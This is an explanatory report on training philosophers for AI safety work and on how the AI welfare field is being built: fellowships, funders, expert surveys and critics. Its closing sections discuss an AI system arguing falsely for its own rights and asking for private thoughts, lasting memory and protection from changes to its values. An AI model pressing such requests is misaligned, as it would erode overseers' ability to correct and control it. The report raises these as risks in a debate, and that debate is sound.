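The Future Impact Group, a non-profit, asks its associates for only 5–10 hours a week on a research project that an experienced lead has already defined. The group's *Our Fellowship* also mentions shared working sessions, help with problems, career advice and guest speakers. Thornley, a graduate of the Center's residency, is one of the leads and has helped to train people who couldn't have attended that residency.

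The projects in "Philosophy for Safe AI" apply ideas from academic philosophy to the design of AI systems. Other projects deal with AI governance and AI sentience. In its spring 2025 round, the Future Impact Group wanted postgraduates in philosophy and computer science, people with machine learning experience, specialists in decision theory and game theory, and generalists who write well. Mixing disciplines could give a philosopher some of the technical help that the Center's fellows got from sharing a building with engineers.

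Thirty weeks at 40 hours a week comes to 1,200 hours. That would take more than two years at 10 hours a week, and more than four and a half years at five. A part-time project gives a philosopher enough time to test an interest in AI or help with a paper, but leading research on how models work takes much more.

Harvard University's *Embedded EthiCS Postdoctoral Fellowship in Philosophy 2023-2024* advertised two-year posts in which philosophers spend half their time on a programme that brings ethics into computer science teaching and half on their own research. They can publish enough to compete for philosophy jobs while working regularly with computer scientists. But they mainly meet these colleagues through teaching, which may not show them how companies develop AI models.

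Joint supervision would address this more directly. A doctoral student could have one supervisor who knows the philosophy and another who builds or tests models. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* describes a related fellowship for people from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature. In 2023 the fellowship paired 18 fellows with 11 mentors and brought them together for six weeks. Some philosophers could cover both sides. Atoosa Kasirzadeh belongs to both the philosophy department and a software department at Carnegie Mellon and works part-time at Google DeepMind, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*. But there are few such people, and philosophy students would have to compete with technical newcomers for their supervision.

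### Jobs at AI companies

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each employ at least six philosophers, according to InternetUA's *Від безробітних до затребуваних* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. One cohort the size of the Center's would therefore match the number of the two companies' known philosophers. The philosopher David Chalmers told the newspaper that demand for philosophers trained in AI exceeds supply, and advises students to go into the area.

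Anthropic's philosophers include Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith and Ben Levinstein. According to Daily Nous, Harvey Lederman announced in July 2026 that he was joining them to work on "alignment and character" and would keep teaching at New York University. A week earlier, the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers. DeepMind's philosophers include Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales and Henry Shevlin. The work there ranges from the ethics of self-driving vehicles to workshops that help engineers think through moral questions.

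Other philosophers do piecework for AI firms. Samuel Elgin, a consultant, gives a model a moral dilemma and asks what people ought to do and why. He challenges the weak points in its answer, then writes a report on how well it reasoned, all without programming. This work is a much smaller commitment than a fellowship and uses skills philosophers already have, but it doesn't teach them how engineers might improve the model's arguments.

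Kagan, in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, doubts that AI companies have created a new career path for philosophers, and a dozen or so jobs at two companies is a poor reason to start a doctorate. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports suspicions of "ethics-washing", or employing philosophers to make a product look responsible. Hiring a philosopher doesn't show whether those suspicions are correct. A case in which a philosopher objected to a planned release and the company changed it would be better evidence of the company's motives.

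### Could philosophers publish a list of problems?

All these arrangements require somebody to pay or supervise a newcomer. Levine's September 2026 invitation to mathematicians requires much less. It is organised by mathematical field, and each section explains why the field matters for safety, goes through a theorem, and ends with at least one open problem that mathematicians can start on without any background in AI safety.

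In one problem, two computer programs can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Each would gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Mathematicians have proved that two FairBots cooperate, although the reasoning looks circular.

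The proof assumes that the programs can search without limit. Real programs have to stop at some point, so Levine asks how long a proof two copies must be able to search for before they cooperate. As a first step, a mathematician could write two simple programs and find the smallest limit at which they cooperate. Everyone would agree on what counts as an answer, and a mathematician could work on the problem without sharing Levine's fears about AI. MIRI turned to mathematicians for the same reason in 2013.

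Philosophers have lists too, but most of the items are topics. The Center asked its applicants whether AI should follow human values, human intentions or social processes. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, invited work on how AI might cause a catastrophe. A philosopher could work on either for years and still not know whether the problem was solved. Another reader of the Center's announcement pointed the organisers to an existing list of alignment problems for philosophers. From that list, the reader most wanted a solution to metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

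Some philosophical questions can be much more precise. Many arguments about AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because power helps achieve almost any goal. J. Dmitri Gallow, a fellow at the Center, used standard decision theory to examine this idea. According to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, he shows that some of the traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals. Because Gallow states his assumptions and framework, a critic can check the reasoning or change one assumption and see what follows.

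That works once people have agreed on the framework, but philosophers often have to choose it. Mathematicians face this difficulty too. Levine wants precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that researchers could use to measure an AI system, but no proof can show that a definition captures what people care about. Levine also leaves what AI ought to do, and who decides, to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics.

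A philosophical problem list could still make progress easier to recognise by including test cases. Its compilers might publish 30 cases in which an AI system affects someone, including some that nearly everyone would call harmful and others they would call harmless. Entrants would propose a definition of harm that fits the cases, and critics would look for counterexamples. Engineers could try a surviving definition in a test, though its survival wouldn't prove it correct. Philosophers already argue by counterexample, so they would need little new training to take part.

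### Professors or students?

The Center brought together doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors. Established philosophers have standing in the discipline, which helps when they ask a leading journal for a special issue or invite colleagues to a workshop. Professors with permanent jobs can also criticise a funder without risking their income. But professors have classes to teach, and after years of work on another subject, they may be less willing to start again with machine learning.

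Students usually have more time to learn, and a thesis on AI would suit the growing number of junior jobs. They also take a bigger risk. If a student spends seven months on AI safety and the funder then starts funding economists instead, the student may have a late thesis and no supervisor who understands the new work.

AI tools may reduce the time both groups need. Philosophy of Computing's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* describes a philosophy lab at the Australian National University that was starting a small cohort in spring 2026, with AI agents to search a collection of more than 1,500 papers. A philosopher can now have an agent write an experiment, but would still need enough technical knowledge to notice when the experiment doesn't test what they wanted.

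Established philosophers seem a better choice than students for the first programme in a new area, because they can set up the journal issues and courses, and provide the supervision, that students will later need. A funder that starts with students has to find supervisors for them elsewhere. Once the journal issues, courses and supervision exist, most of the places should go to students.

### Can a trained philosopher question the field?

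In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who were both fellows at the Center, defend a simple definition of the field. Under this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI.

Many safety researchers would accept that definition if asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers often apply a narrower one in practice, treating work on bias, privacy, misinformation or the theft of artists' work as marginal and describing the field as an effort to prevent catastrophes from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering.

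Harding and Kirk-Giannini then use conceptual engineering, which asks what a term should mean to best serve its purposes, not only how people use it. A field's boundaries affect who works together, what newcomers read, who gets grants and whom politicians call as experts. They conclude that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophes should work together more closely, and that political discussions of AI safety should include both.

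The argument is convincing about who should be included in discussions of AI safety. A senator who asks for a briefing on the subject probably does want to hear about systems that discriminate as well as systems that might help to build a weapon. The argument has less bearing on how to allocate funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, but a funder could accept their definition and still spend everything on preventing extinction because it thinks those projects have the most merit.

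Their paper is also some evidence that funded training leaves room for dissent. In the year it hosted them, the Center published a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI and was preparing a textbook that draws on safety engineering. Two of its former fellows later criticised framing the field in terms of either extinction risk or safety engineering. The Center had invited some criticism from the start by asking in its advertisement whether the existing arguments about existential risk had substantial flaws. Besides Gallow's paper, the fellows' work included one in which Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a certain kind of AI agent reduces the risk of catastrophe.

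But these critics had university posts to return to, and the Center had already chosen them. A philosopher who thought the whole subject was a distraction might not have applied or been accepted. A programme can also unintentionally exclude criticism through the type of work it rewards. OpenAI lists ethics among the priorities of its safety fellowship but is especially interested in work that is "empirically grounded, technically strong". Even a good essay on what "safety" ought to mean would struggle to meet that standard.

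Programmes could protect critics by paying them through their universities and giving up any right to approve what they publish. They could also invite critics back to supervise. Thornley's work at the Center included a paper rejecting a mathematical argument that was popular in AI safety, and he still became a project lead at the Future Impact Group. A programme's tolerance of criticism would be tested more by a fellow who concluded that the next grant should go to privacy research instead.

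## How a field of AI welfare is being started

Eleos AI, which Robert Long runs, is one of the few organisations devoted to AI welfare. In early 2024, perhaps a few dozen people focused on the field's most important questions. Since then the field has gained funders, a newsletter, posts at AI companies and a handful of training programmes. Its organisers can copy or avoid what AI safety did, but they have the added problem that they can't check whether the thing they want to protect exists.

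### The case for preparing now

Something has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, as a dog's do. In *Understanding the Moral Status of Digital Minds*, which 80,000 Hours published in September 2024, Fenwick argues that people may have to decide how to treat AI systems before anyone knows whether those systems have moral status. Fenwick thinks chatbots probably aren't sentient.

The worry is that people could misjudge whether machines can feel. They could treat machines that feel as tools and cause suffering on a vast scale without noticing. Or they could spend money on the welfare of machines that feel nothing, and perhaps drop the safety measures that keep a dangerous system under control.

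Researchers can't yet tell whether an AI system is conscious. Asking the system doesn't help, because a language model learns from human writing how conscious beings talk, and its developer can train it to deny being conscious. A clever system could also pass a behavioural test without feeling anything. Comparing a model's structure with theories of consciousness avoids that problem, but experts disagree about the theories. In a 2020 survey of more than 1,000 philosophers, about 82% rejected or leaned against the idea that any AI system of the time was conscious. Nearly 40% were inclined to think some future systems would be conscious, and about 27% were inclined to think none would.

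Fenwick's main precedent is factory farming, which grew without society ever deciding that cheaper meat was worth the animals' suffering. Producers followed their incentives, and most people didn't know or didn't care. An economy that depends on AI systems could be just as hard to change, so Fenwick wants a field of researchers who can advise governments and companies before the economy reaches that point.

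Lawmakers already face some of these decisions. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon argued that the Ohio bill was too broad, and that the law shouldn't settle whether future AI systems may be conscious. Such advice is useful even if no machine ever feels anything. In a 2023 survey, around 18% of American respondents believed that AI systems were already sentient, and politicians will have to deal with that belief whether or not it is true.

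The argument supports a small field better than a large one. Fenwick puts the chance that conscious digital minds are possible at around 50% or more, but thinks there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that work on the problem will have benefits lasting thousands or millions of years. In the forum post *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?* (2024), Fenwick explained that 80,000 Hours didn't rank the issue among its top problems, partly because no full field yet existed. A few dozen more advisers would be easy to justify on those numbers, but a pipeline the size of AI safety's, with about 2,000 research fellows a year, would be much harder.

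### What 67 experts expected

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The group included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 people who worked on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The respondents estimated when someone would first create a computer system with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

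The median estimate of the chance that a digital mind would exist rose from 4.5% for 2025 to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040. It passed through 50% in 2050 and reached 65% at the end of the century. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 would finish in 2032, when the chance would be about 25%, interpolating between the medians. So there is probably time to train people before the first digital mind, but there may be very little afterwards. Assuming that the first one is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median expert expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its creation. The survey didn't count simpler systems, such as one with the inner life of a mouse, which might raise questions about welfare sooner.

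The experts disagreed about most of what an adviser would need to know, including whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, whether anyone would create them on purpose, and whether their rights would become a major political issue within ten years. Their views on a moratorium until 2040 were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. An adviser could therefore explain the considerations to a minister but couldn't say which conclusion they support. The disagreement also makes the subject harder to teach than machine-learning engineering, where ARENA's teachers can check whether a participant's model works.

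Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. This may not have affected the timing forecasts much. In a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, AI researchers and the American public also gave a median of 2050 for the year by which AI with subjective experience is as likely as not to exist. But the three groups could agree without having good evidence, and nobody has a track record of forecasting machine consciousness.

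### Organisations, posts and money

Eleos AI was a few months old when the survey took place. In 2025 it carried out a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, held a conference in Berkeley and hired staff from OpenAI and the University of Oxford. Jeff Sebo directs New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which studies the moral, legal and political status of animals and AI systems and runs an annual summit.

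Rethink Priorities, which surveyed employers about the value of their hires, also has a team on AI consciousness. The team rated language models on more than 200 indicators from 13 theories of consciousness. The models scored well above a 1960s chatbot and far below humans, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*. Lucius Caviola, who co-wrote the expert survey, launched Cambridge Digital Minds in early 2026 to work on the social and political side of the field. PRISM, a non-profit founded in 2025, helps run its programmes.

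Anthropic employs Kyle Fish as an AI welfare researcher. It also lets some models end distressing conversations and includes welfare assessments in the documents it publishes with new models. Google DeepMind has also hired people to work on AI welfare. Researchers at these companies can examine models that outsiders can't, but their employers have a financial interest in not finding that a product suffers. An outside assessor like Eleos reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic arranged Eleos's access to the models.

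Most of the public funding calls have come from Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker. In 2025, it joined The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures in issuing what The Digital Minds Newsletter describes as the first large-scale call for work on AI consciousness and moral status. The call offered research fellowships, career transition fellowships and funding for applied projects. Longview's *Request for Proposals* offered the same three types of support in 2026, with a deadline of 24 July, and described the shortage of people as the "main bottleneck" to progress.

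Longview expected a typical grant for applied work to be between $50,000 and $2 million, which could pay for a small conference or start an organisation. The research fellowships are for people with a doctorate, a law degree or similar experience. Fellows funded through a university get $55,000 to $120,000 a year plus a research budget of 10% of salary, while those who take the money directly get $80,000 to $150,000 to cover everything. The career development fellowships, as Longview now calls them, give people a few months to a year to move into the field. Candidates might include a civil servant exploring policy, a communications professional who wants to run opinion surveys, or a MATS fellow who wants to keep working with the same mentor.

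Some routes require less commitment. Sentient Futures, which grew out of work on AI and animals, has run a free online course on how AI affects animal welfare, with weekly discussions and no project. Neuromatch, better known for teaching computational neuroscience, has a part-time research programme called *AI Sentience Scholars*. The Future Impact Group, MATS and SPAR have taken on projects about AI sentience or welfare.

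| Route | Length | Pay | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI×Animals course, Sentient Futures | 8 weeks, part-time | None; the course is free | Newcomers, including animal advocates |
| Digital Minds Fellowship, Cambridge | 7 days | £1,000, plus travel and accommodation | Early-career academics and professionals changing field |
| AI Sentience Scholars, Neuromatch | 6 months, part-time | A stipend | Early-career researchers |
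| Career development fellowship, Longview | A few months to a year | A living stipend | Students, people with a mentor, possible founders |
| Research fellowship, Longview | 1–2 years | $55,000–150,000 a year | People with a doctorate or equivalent |

Longview asks all applicants what they would do without the money, which is a first step towards measuring its counterfactual impact. But it also tells applicants for career development fellowships that it favours people who couldn't easily do the work otherwise, so they have a reason to understate their alternatives. Longview could test the answers by checking what rejected applicants went on to do.

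### A week in Cambridge

The Digital Minds Fellowship is the clearest attempt so far to train people specifically for AI welfare. According to *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship (Aug 3–9, Cambridge University)*, Cambridge Digital Minds planned it for 15 people at Jesus College in August 2026, with Rethink Priorities and PRISM as partners. The organisers wanted graduate students and early-career academics, especially philosophers, and professionals from government, policy or industry, but would also consider exceptional people at an earlier stage.

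The week had three modules:

1. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities was to lead two days on how language models work, theories of consciousness and moral status, and what current systems might and might not imply.
2. Two days on society and strategy covered planning for different scenarios, designing policies and speaking to the public.
3. On the fifth day, fellows were to turn an idea into a well-defined project and plan their next steps.

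The organisers promised each fellow a mentor before the week began. They also invited the fellows to a workshop with senior researchers on the last two days.

There doesn't seem to be a public account of how the week went. By late 2026 Cambridge Digital Minds was hiring and had announced a workshop for August 2027, so it evidently plans to continue, but those plans are little evidence of what the first 15 fellows learned or did next.

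The Cambridge fellowship's five days of teaching come to about 40 hours, whereas a three-month fellowship in AI safety involves about 480 hours of full-time work. Each participant in GovAI's winter fellowship, which ran from January to April 2026, carried out a supervised research project, and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes their work. A Cambridge fellow could leave with a project plan but not a finished project. A mentor who has seen someone only before and during one week can't say much about how they do research, and some AI safety employers thought even three months was too short to judge that.

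A week can still help someone decide whether to change career, as Kairos believes short residential workshops can. The field is so small that a two-day workshop could introduce a newcomer to a large share of the people who might supervise or hire them. The week is also cheap, since the 15 stipends total about $20,000, not much more than MATS pays one fellow over 12 weeks. Travel and accommodation would add a good deal to that.

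Fellows need a way to continue their work after the week in Cambridge, but in 2026 the deadline for the year's main funding call, Longview's, fell ten days before the fellowship began. Anyone who found a project in Cambridge was therefore too late to apply, though fellows who had settled on an idea with their mentors beforehand could have applied in time. Moving the deadline a month later or the fellowship a month earlier would fix this.

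BlueDot's course and AI Safety Camp plausibly changed the careers of 6–8% of the people they admitted. At that rate, the Cambridge fellowship would change the career of only about one of its 15 fellows. The rate could be higher because the organisers selected the fellows and gave them mentors, or lower because many were already on their way into the field. A group of 15 is too small for a statistical test, but the organisers could easily phone all the fellows after a year, along with the 15 applicants who came closest to getting in.

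Cambridge Digital Minds has since added another way to find newcomers, the *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, which offers $20,000 for the best entry on how AI systems treat, or should treat, one another. Anyone aged 18 or over can enter, from any discipline, and the judges don't see entrants' names. Entrants can also ask for follow-on funding of roughly $10,000 to $300,000. Someone with a job and no contacts in the field could write 1,500 words for the prize much more easily than take a week off for the fellowship, and the judges would see their work instead of an application form.

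### What carries over from AI safety

Some newcomers are asking what AI safety got wrong. guneyulasturker, who reported the complaint that AI safety's pipeline favours researchers, asked this while planning an organisation to recruit and train people for AI welfare. Longview declined to fund the organisation but paid for guneyulasturker's career transition. The Future Impact Group then contracted guneyulasturker to do some of the planned work, and a job with PRISM and Cambridge Digital Minds followed. Luck seems to matter in this field too, since guneyulasturker attributes the contract to "semi-random networking".

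The complaint about researchers applies only partly to AI welfare. Fenwick thinks most of the important work is research, and a field with so few results doesn't yet need many people to manage programmes. Longview already invites proposals from operations staff, communications professionals and founders, which AI safety's funders were slow to do. A bigger risk may be training the wrong kind of researcher. Cambridge especially wants philosophers, whereas Fenwick thinks much or most of the top-priority work is technical. Longview doesn't list philosophy among the disciplines for its research fellowships, and it is unlikely to fund philosophy of mind with no bearing on practical questions. A philosopher who attended the week in Cambridge would therefore have to apply for one of Longview's other grants or learn to run experiments.

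AI welfare depends on a few funders almost as much as AI safety does. Longview has organised both large funding calls. Macroscopic Ventures, one of its partners in 2025, expects to give much more in future. Good Ventures now appears open to supporting work on digital minds that Coefficient Giving recommends, which would bring in more money, but from the foundation that has funded much of AI safety. PRISM's first money came from Conscium, a company that works on machine consciousness, which at least widens the range of donors.

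These projects share people even more than they share funders. Caviola co-ran the expert survey, started Cambridge Digital Minds, co-writes the newsletter and judges the prize alongside Sebo. Longview pays for its fellows to attend the summit at Sebo's centre, and the Future Impact Group helps Longview assess applicants for career development fellowships. Effective altruism's opportunities board lists the Cambridge week, under the name *Digital Minds Fellowship*, as a way to get more involved in effective altruism.

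Such overlaps are hard to avoid among a few dozen people, but they can do harm even if everyone behaves well. Experienced AI safety researchers often misjudged newcomers, and in AI welfare, someone misjudged by three or four people may have nowhere else to apply. Neuromatch can reach neuroscientists who have never heard of effective altruism, and Longview says it wants religious scholars and people from more countries. Recruiting from these groups would do more to prevent insularity than another course for people who already know one another.

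AI welfare also has few jobs, probably fewer per trainee than AI safety. Fenwick knew of only a few openings in 2024. In early 2026 Sebo's centre, one of the field's main employers, advertised for one full-time and one part-time researcher. Fifteen new fellows a year is a lot for a field that had a few dozen specialists two years earlier. Longview's larger grants could create posts, but a career development fellowship lasts at most about a year, and someone who gives up a job for one may not find another job afterwards. Fenwick's advice to build a career in AI safety or AI governance first is therefore sensible for many people, and those who follow it will bring AI safety's habits of thought into AI welfare.

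One commenter who answered guneyulasturker thinks this has already happened. The commenter accused both fields of assuming that any sufficiently capable AI system will resemble an animal. Animals evolved as single actors that must survive to reproduce, but developers don't have to build AI that way. The commenter suggests that carefully designed systems might be safer and perhaps incapable of suffering.

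The commenter's word "dogma" is too strong. Fenwick's simplest argument for machine consciousness starts from a computer copy of a human brain, but it then compares minds with flight, which helicopters achieve without working like birds. Longview wants research on whether an AI system's identity lies in its character, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its hardware, a question that hardly arises for animals. Still, the expert survey counted only systems with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. The Cambridge modules also don't mention designing AI so that the problem never comes up, though a single session on that would be easy to add.

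### Would the field prejudge its own question?

People who think AI systems can't matter morally are unlikely to spend a week learning how to protect them. The field could therefore fill with people who already believe AI systems can matter morally, and who would then advise governments on that question. Some of its leading figures have already taken a public position. In *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, Berg (2025) argued that it is "no longer tenable" to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AI systems are conscious. Soon afterwards, Berg founded Reciprocal Research, a non-profit that studies AI consciousness. Sentient Futures, formerly AI for Animals, has roots in the animal movement, where most people start from the view that humans care about too few beings.

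Funders and career advisers have tried to discourage advocacy for AI. Fenwick is wary of anyone who sees themselves as an advocate for AI at this stage. Longview prefers "rigorous and open-minded approaches" to advocacy, and warns that too much sympathy for AI models could block measures to reduce risks.

The field's published conclusions are better evidence than its statements of intent. In 2023, 19 researchers, including Long, checked AI systems against several scientific theories and concluded that probably none of them was conscious. Rethink Priorities' model put language models far below humans. Berg's claim is also weaker than it may sound, since a possibility can be unlikely and still worth taking seriously. So far, then, people who care about the question have been able to give sceptical answers. This will be harder once they have staff to pay, because an organisation that studies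 AI welfare can't easily raise money after concluding that AI systems have no welfare.

Programmes could check for bias with a simple survey. Cambridge could ask fellows, before and after the week, how likely they think it is that current systems are conscious, and ask rejected applicants the same question. If fellows' first estimates are far higher than those of other academics, the admissions process is attracting believers. If their estimates all rise during the week, the teaching may be one-sided. The organisers could also invite someone like the neuroscientist Anil Seth to teach. He argues that consciousness belongs to living things and that real artificial consciousness is unlikely, but has said that people shouldn't dismiss the possibility altogether.

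### Too early, or harmful?

Critics say a few more fellowships may not help, because philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries without agreeing. Fenwick replies that researchers have made progress with animals. People now widely accept that many of them can suffer, and recent work has made a case that insects may feel pain. Much technical and policy work can also go ahead without a theory of consciousness. The forum post *Open strategic questions for digital minds* concedes that nobody will settle AI systems' moral status soon and asks what would be "robustly good to do now". For example, Bradford Saad, Caviola's co-author, thinks keeping the weights of old models sets a valuable precedent, although he doubts it helps the models directly.

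It might also be better to wait, because advanced AI could answer these questions for people. The expert survey offers some support for this, as 89% of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Fenwick replies that an AI system might argue falsely for its own rights, or that its makers might train it never to raise the subject. AI could speed up the research, but people would still need some expertise of their own to decide whether to trust its conclusions about the moral status of AI.

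Other critics think the work does harm. The Cipher Brief's *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) describes AI systems as "internally hollow" and argues that giving them rights would rupture existing political and ethical frameworks. It also opposes training them to behave as if they had feelings. In 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, urged developers not to build AI that seems conscious because there is "zero evidence" that it is. Long replied that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barriers to building conscious systems in the near future. This correction concerns future systems and isn't evidence that any present system is conscious.

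Suleyman's advice about design is compatible with training people in AI welfare. Someone has to judge when a chatbot gives users a false impression of feeling, and that takes much the same knowledge as judging whether the impression is true. The Cipher Brief's certainty is harder to defend, because a confident "no" needs as much support as a confident "yes" if experts can't agree on a theory of consciousness.

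The most serious objection comes from people worried about AI safety. J Bostock argued on LessWrong that an AI system which asks for lasting memory, private thoughts and protection from changes to its values is asking people to give up the tools they use to control it. A dangerous system could make the same requests, and someone trained to take them seriously might grant them. Redwood Research argued on its podcast that some protections could instead make AI systems more willing to cooperate with people. The surveyed experts didn't agree on either view, and pointed out that AI safety and AI welfare also compete for money and talent.

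Both arguments could be right about different measures. Developers lose almost no control by letting a model leave an abusive conversation, but they could lose a great deal by promising never to change its values. Advisers would have to know enough about AI safety to tell these cases apart. Longview looks for this knowledge by favouring applicants who understand how welfare work interacts with catastrophic risk. The Cambridge week could teach it by giving fellows a list of requests from an AI system and having a safety researcher argue against each one.
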